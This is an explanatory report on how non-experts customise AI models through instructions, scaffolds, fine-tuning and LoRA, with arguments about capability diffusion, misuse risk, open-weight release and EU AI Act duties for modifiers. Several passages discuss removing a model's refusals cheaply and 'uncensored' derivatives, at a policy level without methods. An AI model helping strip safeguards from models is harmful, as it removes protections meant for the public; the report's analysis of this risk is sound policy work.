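# Customised AI models built by non-experts: how they spread capability and what risks they bring

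## What it means to customise a model, and who does it

A customised AI model is an existing AI system that someone has adapted for their own purpose. The adaptation can range from writing a page of standing instructions to retraining the system on new data. Non-experts can now do both. Here, a non-expert is anyone without professional training in machine learning, whatever their skill in other fields. Companies sell retraining as an online service, and capable models are free to download. The practice matters for public policy because it gives many more people abilities that a few laboratories developed, and because anyone who can adapt a model can often also remove the protections its developer built in.

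### Weights and training

A large language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that these weights determine how the model responds to whatever a user types. Changing them therefore changes the model's answers.

Developers set the weights in two stages. In pretraining, a computer goes through a huge body of text, predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) and adjusts the weights after every prediction. Leading models have a trillion or more weights and learn from tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a research article from Thinking Machines, a company that sells model customisation. Pretraining is the expensive stage. The resulting model can continue a text but is a poor assistant. Post-training covers all the later training that turns this raw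 model into a usable assistant or agent. It uses far less data, in the form of sample answers, human preferences between answers, and problems with checkable solutions. Developers also train the model to refuse dangerous requests at this stage. These refusals, along with filters and account monitoring, make up a model's safeguards.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. It uses the same techniques as post-training, but anyone with access to the model can do it, and they start from pretraining that somebody else has paid for. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) identifies this saving as the reason outsiders can add capabilities to downloadable models cheaply.

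How much an outsider can customise a model depends on who holds its weights. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model, but outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service. A frontier model, one of the most capable general models at a given date, may be either. Özcan and colleagues avoid the term "open source" because many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data or code, so nobody else could rebuild the model from scratch. This hardly matters for customisation, because the weights are enough. Developers cannot recall weights once people have copied them, and licences offer only weak control. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's terms forbade.

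Some developers of closed models let customers send in training data and use the retrained model, without handing over the weights. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes this as bringing closed models closer to open ones in risk.

### Customising without changing the weights

The simplest method requires only clear writing. A user writes standing instructions, such as "answer as a patient tutor of organic chemistry, and never give the solution first", and the service places them ahead of every conversation. OpenAI introduced its version, custom GPTs, in 2023, according to PromptHub's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 roundup*. The instructions don't change the model itself, which processes them again each time. This costs almost nothing. One model listed in Mistral's *Changelog* for October 2026 costs $0.15 per million input tokens, so a thousand-token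 instruction adds about 15 cents to the price of a thousand questions. The user can undo the customisation by deleting the text.

Users can also customise a model by attaching documents and tools, which again leaves the weights unchanged but alters the material the model can consult and the actions it can take. Mistral's Vibe, an assistant the French company launched in May 2026, comes with document libraries, connectors and scheduled tasks. At the price just given, a manual of 100,000 tokens costs a cent and a half each time the model reads it in full. Removing a document or revoking a tool's permission is easy, but doing so does not undo actions the assistant has already taken, such as sending an email.

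The scaffold is next in difficulty. It is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The model proposes a step, the software executes it and feeds back the result, and the model proposes another. A model in a scaffold that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision is called an agent. Microsoft explained the need for scaffolds when it introduced one of its own in October 2026: "A model can reason about a task. Completing that task takes more". Building a scaffold can mean programming, but Microsoft (2025) also advertises low-code and no-code tools for it. Costs grow with the number of steps, because the model processes much of the same material again at each one. At the October price, the input for a hundred steps of 20,000 tokens each costs 30 cents, and a frontier model would cost more.

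The owner of an agent can switch it off, and the supplier of a closed model can stop it by cutting off access. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, since November 2026 businesses that resell Google's models can attach an anonymous label to each end user, so that Google can trace a violation to one person without acting against the whole project. No outside supplier can cut off an agent that runs an open-weight model on its owner's computer.

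### Customising by changing the weights

Hosted fine-tuning, in which a company retrains a model on a customer's data, requires little technical work from the customer. In Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, the customer uploads a file of sample conversations, picks a base model and presses a button; training takes minutes to hours. The technical settings can be left at their defaults, but the data need more care. The service accepts as few as ten examples, but Microsoft warns that ten will not noticeably change the model, suggests starting with 50 good ones and recommends hundreds or thousands. Poor examples can make the model worse. The scarce skill is therefore judging what a good answer looks like, and a nurse or a tax adviser may be better at that in their own field than a machine-learning engineer.

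A model can also learn from scores instead of sample answers. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model attempts each problem several times, and an automatic grader's scores steer the training. *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning* (2026), an announcement from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, presents this as a way for developers to customise a model with a small set of prompts and no large labelled dataset.

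Training a small model is cheap. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) lists a price of $0.44 per million tokens, from July 2026, for training a model of 8 billion weights on Thinking Machines' Tinker service. A job of 50 million tokens, the equivalent of several hundred novels, would cost $22. Keeping the tuned model available can cost more than training it. Microsoft, for example, bills by the hour for a tuned model in service, whether or not anyone uses it. The customer can delete the model, and the host can also withdraw it. A tuned model at OpenAI stops working when OpenAI retires the model it was built on. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 23 October 2026 as the date for the tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

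Builders who don't want to depend on a host can download an open-weight model and train it on their own or rented processors, but they then have to choose and run the training software themselves. Huynh estimates that Tinker costs roughly two to four times as much as bare computing power for small models, though he was writing for Beam, a company that rents out computing power. If builders publish the altered model, it is called a derivative model. They can later delete the original posting but not the copies. The same is true of safeguard-stripped models, which are derivatives that somebody has deliberately altered so that they no longer refuse requests. These are often labelled "uncensored".

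Merging and quantising change a model's weights without further training. Merging combines the weights of two or more models that descend from the same base. Chan and colleagues describe researchers who merged a model tuned on a language with one tuned on a task, and got a model that could do the task in that language. Quantising stores each weight at lower precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. One method that Chan and colleagues cite lets a given machine run models two to three times as large. Both operations need little beyond computer time and storage. Quantising discards information, so undoing it requires the original file. Once others have downloaded a merged model, nobody can withdraw a contribution from their copies.

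### Why fine-tuning is cheap

Most of these services, and most hobbyists, rely on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. The saving is a matter of simple arithmetic. A model's weights sit in rectangular tables, or matrices. Let W be one of them, with d rows and k columns. Full fine-tuning may adjust all d × k numbers. LoRA instead learns an update in the form of a product of two thin matrices:

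W′ = W + c·BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and c is a fixed scaling constant. The builder chooses the rank r, which is small. Training has to find only r(d + k) numbers. With d = k = 4,096, the full matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers, while a rank-16 update holds 16 × 8,192 = 131,072, or 0.8% as many. B starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as before. Discarding A and B later restores the original model.

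The same proportions hold across a whole model. For Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion weights, Thinking Machines counts 0.70 billion trained numbers at rank 256. The count is proportional to the rank, so rank 16 needs about 44 million. At two bytes each, these take up about 88 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the model itself. The University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* also puts these add-ons, or adapters, at tens of megabytes, and notes that a user can swap adapters without reloading the base model. LoRA also reduces the memory needed for training. Full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many processors as running the model, while LoRA takes only slightly more than running it. Combining LoRA with quantisation cut the memory needed for fine-tuning 15-fold in work that Chan and colleagues cite.

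Whether LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning depends on the amount of data. Thinking Machines compared the two on Llama and Qwen models, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512, and found equal performance on the small and medium datasets typical of post-training. LoRA fell behind once the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity. For reinforcement learning, even rank 1 was enough, which the company attributes to how little information this kind of training provides. Ten thousand problems with 32 attempts each, every attempt marked right or wrong, supply at most 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-weight model has 3 million numbers in which to store them.

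Thinking Machines has a product to sell, and others are more reserved about LoRA. Google Cloud says in *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* that full fine-tuning has higher potential quality. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different internal structure, so two models with equal scores on one test may still differ elsewhere. Researchers do agree that LoRA does worse on very large datasets of the kind used in pretraining, which makes it a poor way to build a model's broad knowledge, though it is a cheap way to adjust an existing model.

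### Who still sells it

In January 2024 Stanford HAI named six companies that offered hosted fine-tuning or had announced it: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon. OpenAI has since closed its self-serve platform to new customers, on 7 May 2026, and to lapsed customers, on 2 July. Its remaining customers lose the ability to start new jobs on 6 January 2027. Tessl, a software company, links the retreat to newer models that need less fine-tuning to do what customers want. Mistral opened a fine-tuning service in June 2024, but Mistral's *Fine-tuning API (legacy)* now marks it as deprecated. The company now promotes Forge instead, which VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models* describes as a training platform for enterprises and governments, a different clientele from individual developers.

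Other companies still offer fine-tuning. Google Cloud made it generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November 2026. Microsoft's list of models in May 2026 ranged from GPT-4o to o4-mini, and also included GPT-5 in private preview and four open-weight models. In July, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Amazon's own Nova models, Meta's Llama 3 family and one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* announced that the service of the same name was open to everybody and included an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. In July 2026 the company added its own model, Inkling, which customers can download or tune on Tinker. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the firm was focusing on customisation rather than on beating OpenAI and Anthropic in benchmark tests.

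Self-serve retraining of the newest closed models has become scarce. Google's November announcements of Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon do not include tuning in their long lists of supported features. People who want to retrain a model in late 2026 will mostly have to use an older or smaller closed model, or open weights. If customers of the services that are closing move to open weights, more retraining will happen where no developer can monitor or reverse it. Nobody appears to have counted how many customers have moved.

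### Who the builders are

Ordinary users write instructions, attach files and assemble agents from ready-made parts. Hobbyists go further, for their own interest or for small projects. In the Google forum post *Can non-enterprise users still access gemini, nano banana, and veo models*, a solo developer with a personal Gmail account worries about losing the ability to fine-tune after Google rebranded its platform for enterprises. Volunteer groups adapt models to languages that large developers neglect.

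Company teams have budgets, private data and procedures. On Microsoft's platform, for example, an employee with permission to train a model may still lack permission to deploy it. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, the Microsoft employee davevoutila (2026) put the number of customers using tuned versions of those two models in the hundreds. That is small compared with the more than 200,000 text-generation models that Özcan and colleagues found on Hugging Face, the main public repository, in July 2025. Laboratory researchers, in universities and AI companies, fine-tune models to study them or to develop better methods. They are experts, and their work often reaches everyone else as free software.

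It is hard to tell from the outside whether a model's builder is an expert, and few studies measure what builders actually know. Most infer that a builder is a non-expert from the use of a no-code tool, a personal account, or a vendor's promise that customers need no "deep machine learning expertise", which describes the customers the vendor hopes for. Claims about what "non-experts" have built therefore often rest on claims about what the tools make possible. An anonymous derivative may come from a teenager following a guide or from a professional engineer working in their free time. AI agents can now also do part of the tuning, which makes it even harder to judge a builder's skill from the model.

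Debate about customisation centres on four questions. The first is how far it spreads abilities from a few actors to many, which is called capability diffusion. The second is whether a specialist, a model tuned for one task or field, can match or beat a generalist, a model meant for nearly all of them. The answer depends partly on elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance on a task, because a carefully tuned specialist will look good beside a poorly prompted generalist. The third is whether thousands of small adaptations hasten artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, or merely spread what the leading laboratories have already achieved. The fourth is how dangerous customised models are, which involves measuring both uplift, how much better people do at a task with a model than without it, and marginal risk, the risk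 a model adds beyond the tools already available.

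## Arguments about how customisation spreads capability and risk

Much of the early work on customised models consisted of argument and simple arithmetic, because the harms that worried people had not yet happened. This kind of reasoning can show which facts matter and whether a change would raise or lower risk, but not how large the risk is, since the numbers that determine its size are usually guesses.

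### Cheaper fine-tuning and more attackers

In 2023 Chan and colleagues argued step by step that easier fine-tuning of downloadable models increases danger. They treat risk as the product of hazard (how severe and common the sources of harm are), exposure (how much people come into contact with them) and vulnerability (how badly people suffer when they do). Their argument covers only hazard, so even if it is sound, total risk could fall if society became less vulnerable at the same time.

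Fine-tuning is becoming more accessible partly because it is getting cheaper. Methods such as LoRA and quantisation reduce the cost, as does using a strong model to write training examples for a weaker one. People can also share the cost by training one model jointly over slow internet links, or by tuning separate models and merging them. In one experiment that Chan and colleagues cite, training a model on scattered machines took only 1.7 to 3.5 times as long as in a data centre, even though the network was 100 times slower.

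Chan and colleagues argue that cheaper fine-tuning would increase malicious use, giving the example of small non-state groups that want to carry out a chemical attack. Cheaper fine-tuning does not alter what such a group hopes to gain, which depends on its motives, but it does make an attack easier and less risky to attempt. A tuned model could coach the group through gaps in its knowledge, whereas looking for a human expert might bring it to the attention of the police. Because groups differ in how much they want to attack and how hard they would find it, Chan and colleagues conclude that some groups that would otherwise have held back would act, though not that every group would.

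The argument holds only if attackers can use the cheaper tuning. Chan and colleagues see the programming as a minor obstacle because there are many tutorials and free tools, and they expect removing a model's refusals to cost very little. They are much less sure that a group could add knowledge the model lacks, because suitable training data may be hard to find and practical laboratory skill is often not written down. They also think the models of 2023 were not yet much help with the task in their example, and they aim the argument at later models.

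The argument also requires that defenders gain less than attackers do. Chan and colleagues argue that states can already pay for any model they need, but are held back by a lack of evidence about who was behind an attack and by the limits of their jurisdiction. Cheaper fine-tuning helps with neither. This step looks weak because it treats defence mainly as states deterring attackers. Hospitals, software maintainers and small companies also defend themselves by fixing weaknesses, and their budgets are as tight as many attackers'. Chan and colleagues partly concede this, noting that cheaper tuning could improve the automated search for software flaws, in which case total damage might fall even as the number of attacks rose.

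Chan and colleagues also worry that cost sharing could make oversight harder. If volunteers can pool their computers or merge their specialist models, some of the resulting models may be capable enough to need testing for dangerous abilities. Testing takes time, money and experts, and nobody can easily require it of a loose group of developers, some of them anonymous. An outside body that offered to do the testing might not keep up, in which case the number of capable but untested models would grow. Chan and colleagues call merging on this scale highly speculative. They leave to later research the question of who is liable when a derivative causes harm.

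One objection is that large companies benefit from cheaper methods too, so outsiders do not catch up. Chan and colleagues reply that companies run short of people before money. OpenAI had about 375 employees in 2023, far fewer than the open-source community as a whole, so outsiders will take up many projects, good and bad, that no company would get round to. Another objection is that dangerous abilities will spread anyway as pretraining gets cheaper. Chan and colleagues reply that this would take much longer than downloading and tuning an existing model. They calculate that if GPT-4 cost $100 million to train and that cost halves every nine months, training a model of the same standard will cost $1,000 after about 12 years.

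### Who gains when costs fall

Followers and leaders both benefit as AI gets cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model. An actor spends an amount i on computing power for training. The price of hardware determines how many operations the money buys, f_h(i), and the quality of the available algorithms determines how well a model performs after that many operations:

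performance = f_a(f_h(i))

As hardware and algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys better performance each year, which they call the performance effect, and this lets the biggest spenders reach new abilities first. Between 2017 and 2021, the largest developers moved on to much harder tasks.

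A hypothetical example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose that a dollar buys ten times as much training each year as the year before, and that a leader spends $100 million while a hobbyist spends $10,000. The leader's budget is 10,000 times larger, so the hobbyist needs four years to reach the leader's present level, and the leader advances for those four years too. If the leader also raises its spending tenfold, the hobbyist will need five years to match the new level. Leaders have raised their spending. Pilz and colleagues put the cost of training GPT-3 in 2020 at about $4.6 million, and cite a reported figure of up to $100 million for GPT-4 three years later.

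The lead matters less on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Software has recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model adds almost nothing and followers catch up. The same would be true of a harmful task that a moderately good model could do well enough.

Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in large general models built by the biggest spenders, and to spread from there. They allow that some specialist models may be exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing power of GPT-3, and they suggest that similar biological tools could be misused.

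The argument so far assumes that actors can use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues drop this assumption later in the paper, in the part that matters most for customised models. Once a leading developer publishes its weights, the hobbyist in the example no longer has to wait four years. The delay then depends on the developer's decision to publish and on the hardware needed to run the model. The best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, so hardware is not much of a barrier.

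Running a model has become cheaper very quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The estimate is based on the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games at different dates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall, of 5- to 10-fold a year for frontier models, and cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold. The table applies the three main figures to a job that costs $10,000 to run today.

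| Yearly fall in cost | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | $2,000 | $400 | $80 |
| 10-fold | $1,000 | $100 | $10 |
| 13-fold | $769 | $59 | $4.55 |

A constant rate is a simplification. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached level falls about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. At the slower rate, the $59 job would cost about $13 after a year, not $4.55. They also warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in practice. Real work needs retries, checks and often a person to approve the result, and those costs may fall much more slowly. The estimate also covers only the cost of running a model, while Pilz and colleagues wrote about the cost of training one, so it shows how fast the use of an ability can spread but is little guide to how fast people could build it from scratch.

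The economist Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, takes the same estimate as a reason to think that open models threaten the leading companies less than they appear to, because those companies' own models also get cheaper. This is the performance effect in a market. The argument gives little reassurance about misuse, because someone who needs only a certain level of help is no worse off when a better model exists elsewhere.

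### Many people, each with a small chance

Another argument starts from numbers alone. Suppose that N people each have a probability p of causing a disaster in a given year, and that their actions are independent. The chance that none of them does so is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so the chance of at least one disaster is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a million, P is about 10% for 100,000 people and 63% for a million. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured p and P depends heavily on it. If p is one in a billion, the yearly chance for a million people is only 0.1%. The formula still shows that a risk too small to notice in any one person can become large across a population, and that it builds up over time. A yearly chance of 10% comes to about 65% over ten years.

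Independence is a doubtful assumption, because many people tune the same few base models and so meet the same obstacles. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a widely used model can really help with some attack, making p one in 100,000, and a 90% chance that it cannot, making p zero. The average is still one in a million, so the expected number of disasters among a million people is unchanged, but the chance of at least one drops from 63% to about 10%. The disasters would be concentrated in the bad case, where the world would face about ten a year.

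People also differ in how likely they are to cause a disaster. When individual chances are small, P depends almost entirely on their sum. Suppose that among a million users, 100 each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster and the rest have none. The sum is 0.1, and P is again about 10%. Adding another million harmless hobbyists would not change P. The number of people who download or tune a model is therefore a poor guide to danger. The danger depends far more on how many of them are hostile or reckless and how much the model helps those few. According to Chan and colleagues, falling costs also have their effect through these factors.

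The basic formula also omits defenders. If they stop nine attempts in ten, the 63% falls to about 10%, as it would if nine-tenths of the people were removed. So the calculation alone cannot show whether governments should limit access or strengthen defences. That depends on which is easier, and the answer will differ for computer viruses and biological ones.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the worry about numbers in his 2019 article *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his best-known example, nuclear weapons turn out to be easy to make from common materials. A few people in any large population would want to use them, and ordinary policing would be too slow to stop them. The hypothesis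 is that technology will at some point reach a level at which devastation is extremely likely unless societies become much better at preventive policing and global governance.

Bostrom's hypothesis is conditional, and it does not show that a tuned language model is or will be a black ball. It does explain why some people see wide access as a different kind of risk from other product risks, because if one user in a million can do unlimited damage, the good conduct of all the others does not make up for it. The remedies also carry dangers. Bostrom discusses surveillance of everybody, and recognises that a government could use it for oppression.

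Well-meaning people can also cause harm. In 2016, Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described what they call the unilateralist's curse, which arises when several well-meaning parties can each take an action alone and each has to judge whether it would do good. The action goes ahead if even one of them thinks it would, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic judgement. Suppose that publishing a model would do one unit of net harm, and that each developer's estimate of its value has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of one unit. A single developer would have a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that publishing is beneficial. The chance that at least one developer makes this mistake would be 58% with five developers judging separately and 82% with ten.

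Open-weight release fits this pattern fairly well. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" (2016) suggests that parties in this position should give weight to the others' judgement before acting alone. Developers who compete with one another, or who distrust one another's motives, may not do so. The curse also applies to vetoes. If any one of ten regulators can block a release, the most pessimistic regulator decides the outcome, and useful models will be withheld too often.

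### The case for wider access

Critics say these arguments compare open models with a world in which attackers have no help at all. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made this point in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) and proposed that researchers measure marginal risk. An analyst would start with a specific threat, such as targeted scam emails, and assess how much of it already exists and how well current defences cope. They would then look for evidence that open models make it worse, and assess how hard the additional harm would be to defend against. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed studies of several kinds of misuse and concluded that research at the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk for most of them.

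This standard is fair, and it rules out some weak evidence, since a model that gives dangerous information adds little risk if a search engine gives the same information as quickly. But if analysts compare each new model only with the last, each increase in risk may look small while the total grows large. They can avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what a person could do with the tools of 2022. Comparison with the fixed baseline shows how much the danger has grown, while comparison with current tools shows what withholding the next model would achieve.

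Defenders gain from customisation too. A company can tune a model to spot fraud in its own records, and a maintainer can use an agent to look for software flaws before attackers exploit them. Pilz and colleagues add that the leading developers could use their superior models for defence, and could run more copies even where performance has reached a ceiling. How much this helps varies by field. A patch fixes a software flaw on every computer that installs it, but a strong model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Pilz and colleagues think that biotechnology may greatly favour attackers. Only reports of real attacks can show which side has gained more so far.

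Restricting access also concentrates power. Chan and colleagues, though concerned about hazards, warn that corporations and states with exclusive use of the best models could shape what the public believes and steer how AI enters society. Civil society groups with their own models could check the claims of powerful institutions. In the earlier formula, limiting access reduces N but gives far more capability to each remaining actor, which may increase the damage any one of them could do. This argument supports general access to capable models more strongly than it supports publishing every ability without safeguards, since fact-checking groups do not need help with chemical weapons.

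Chan and colleagues also see benefits for speakers of neglected languages and for independent researchers, who need to alter models to study how the models fail.

Some researchers accept that dangerous abilities will spread and focus on the time before they do. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this interval an adaptation buffer. It begins when a few frontier developers reach an ability, and others follow as costs fall. She argues that trying to stop the spread altogether would require ever more intrusive control of computers and software. Toner wants governments to use the interval to prepare, such as by strengthening cyber defences or disease surveillance. Pilz and colleagues take a similar view of what they call the critical period, and propose that large developers test for dangerous abilities and share the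 findings with governments.

The argument depends on how long the buffer lasts and what people do with it. Chan and colleagues had in mind a buffer of about 12 years before individuals could afford to train a GPT-4 themselves, enough time to develop broad-spectrum antiviral drugs or reform liability law. With open weights the buffer may be a year or less, which is long enough to fix many known software flaws but hardly long enough to bring a new drug into use. The buffer is also wasted if developers fail to notice a dangerous ability in frontier models, and Pilz and colleagues warn that some of these abilities may be discovered only after a model is in wide use.

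### Weights that nobody can recall

The adaptation argument favours caution about when to publish weights, because publication ends the waiting period for good. A developer that withholds a model can still release it later, but it cannot take back a released model, whatever it learns afterwards. Özcan and colleagues say that open-weight models have "no undo button". This irreversibility matters most when the risks are uncertain and further testing would reduce the uncertainty.

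A developer also has to consider how others will tune the model, merge it and build better scaffolds for it in the years after release. A model that is harmless with the methods of 2026 may be less so with those of 2028, when copies will still be available. Ordinary pre-release tests do not cover this, so Chan and colleagues call for safeguards that survive later modification. They cite early work on models that resist tuning for a specific harmful task, and on deleting dangerous knowledge from a model so that attackers cannot unlock it.

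Although release is irreversible, withholding a model is not always the right choice. Withholding denies the model's benefits to the researchers, companies and language communities that would have used it. It also achieves less when a rival is about to publish something similar, or when a thief could copy the weights from the developer's computers, a danger that Pilz and colleagues discuss. The risk from a released model can also fall over time, because defences improve while the model stays the same unless somebody improves it.

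Özcan and colleagues propose a middle course, in which developers open a model in stages as they gather evidence that it is safe. Developers could first offer access through their own service, then give outside researchers the weights under supervision, and finally publish the weights. They can reverse every stage except the last, as long as nobody leaks the weights. The proposal needs a common standard for what counts as safe enough, but Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that none existed.

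### Who answers for a modified model

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, but it does not specify when someone who modifies another party's model becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most advanced models). The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

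If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the Commission substitutes a third of 10^23 operations, or a third of 10^25 if the original counts as a model with systemic risk. It uses these figures because it generally treats a model trained with more than 10^23 operations as general-purpose, and the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 is among the most capable.

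A hobbyist comes nowhere near any of these limits. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token. Tuning a model of 8 billion parameters on 10 million tokens therefore takes:

6 × 8,000,000,000 × 10,000,000 = 4.8 × 10^17 operations

A third of 10^23 is about 70,000 times the hobbyist's compute. For most recent models, the ordinary test requires even more. Because the original training and the tuning involve the same number of parameters, the comparison depends only on the number of tokens. If the original model learned from 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta reported for Llama 3.1, the modifier would have to train it on 5 trillion more, which is 500,000 times the hobbyist's dataset.

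Modifiers who cross the threshold have limited duties. They must document the change, summarise the new training data and adopt a copyright policy for it. Those who modify a model with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act's definitions refer to supply "in the course of a commercial activity", which may exclude many hobbyists, even those who give their models away to thousands of people. A company that builds a lightly tuned model into a product can still have separate duties as the provider of that product.

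The rule is guidance, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* still stated the one-third test in April 2026 and said the Commission would base its enforcement on the guidelines. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three weeks later, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 revision of the Act, delayed some requirements and simplified others for smaller organisations. *EU AI Act implementation*, a November commentary by the research project ALFIE, does not include the test for modifiers among the main changes, so the test probably still applies.

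Computing power is convenient for regulators because it is easy to estimate, but it is a poor measure of what a modification does. Removing a model's refusals can take very little training and may change its risk more than extensive training in Portuguese would. Under the Commission's principle, a significant change in systemic risk should make the modifier a provider, yet the FAQ says that this happens "specifically" above the one-third compute threshold. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a proposal by the researchers Hacker and Holweg to classify modifications by type instead. Substantial fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from feedback and jailbreaking would count as substantial modifications, but standing instructions and minor fine-tuning would not. Anyone who removed a model's safeguards would then be legally responsible as its provider, although regulators would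 still have to find them.

Thresholds also miss abilities that builders obtain without much training. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists ways to reach frontier capabilities below a training limit, including fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and letting a model compute for longer when it answers. None of the threshold rules it reviews attaches any duty to the computing a model does when it answers. The Commission expects few modifiers to meet its test at present, but it describes the test as forward-looking and says its approach may change as people put more computing power into modifications.

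## Experiments comparing narrowly tuned models with general ones

In the first well-known experiments on how much ability a little extra training can add, large companies rather than amateurs built specialist models for finance and medicine. Within months, other researchers found that a general model with good prompts could match or beat these models.

### Finance and medicine

Bloomberg, the financial-data company, announced BloombergGPT in March 2023, a model with 50 billion weights that its engineers had pretrained from scratch. About half of the text they collected was financial (363 billion tokens of filings, news and other documents) and the rest was general (345 billion). Training took about 1.3 million processor-hours. Shijie Wu and colleagues reported in *BloombergGPT* (2023) that the model beat open models of similar size on financial tasks and kept up with them on general ones.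 They did not test it against GPT-4, which OpenAI released the same month.

Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared GPT-4 with BloombergGPT in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* Bloomberg never released its model, so they relied on its published scores. On questions that require calculations from company reports, GPT-4 got about 76% right and BloombergGPT 43%. GPT-4 was also better at classifying the tone of financial news. BloombergGPT was slightly better at identifying the names of people and companies in financial agreements, but a small conventional model trained for that one task easily beat both.

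In medicine, too, a general model overtook specially tuned ones. Google's Med-PaLM, which Karan Singhal and colleagues introduced in December 2022, scored about 67% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5% in May 2023. That November, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reported 90.2% for GPT-4 without medical tuning, in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* Their software found practice questions similar to each exam question and added them to the prompt, along with worked reasoning GPT-4 had written earlier. It then asked the exam question five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and took the most common answer.

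With a plain prompt, GPT-4 scored about 82%, below Med-PaLM 2. Better prompting was enough to put GPT-4 ahead. The prompting method relied on a bank of medical practice questions, so GPT-4 had specialist material to draw on even though its weights were unchanged.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of tuning, because the specialist and the generalist were built on different base models. Daniel Jeong and colleagues avoided this problem in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) by comparing publicly available medical models with the base models they were built on, and by choosing the best prompt for each model separately. With three examples in the prompt, the medical language models were better in 12.1% of comparisons, statistically tied in 49.8% and worse in 38.2%. Much of the apparent benefit of medical tuning had come from comparing a well-prompted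 specialist with a badly prompted base model.

Tuning by experts can still improve a model substantially. Google's MedGemma, an open-weight medical model from 2025 with 27 billion weights, scored 87.7% on MedQA, against about 75% for the general model of the same size it was built from. DeepSeek's R1, a much larger general model, scored about three points higher than MedGemma, but Google estimated that it cost ten times as much to run.

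### Where specialists still win

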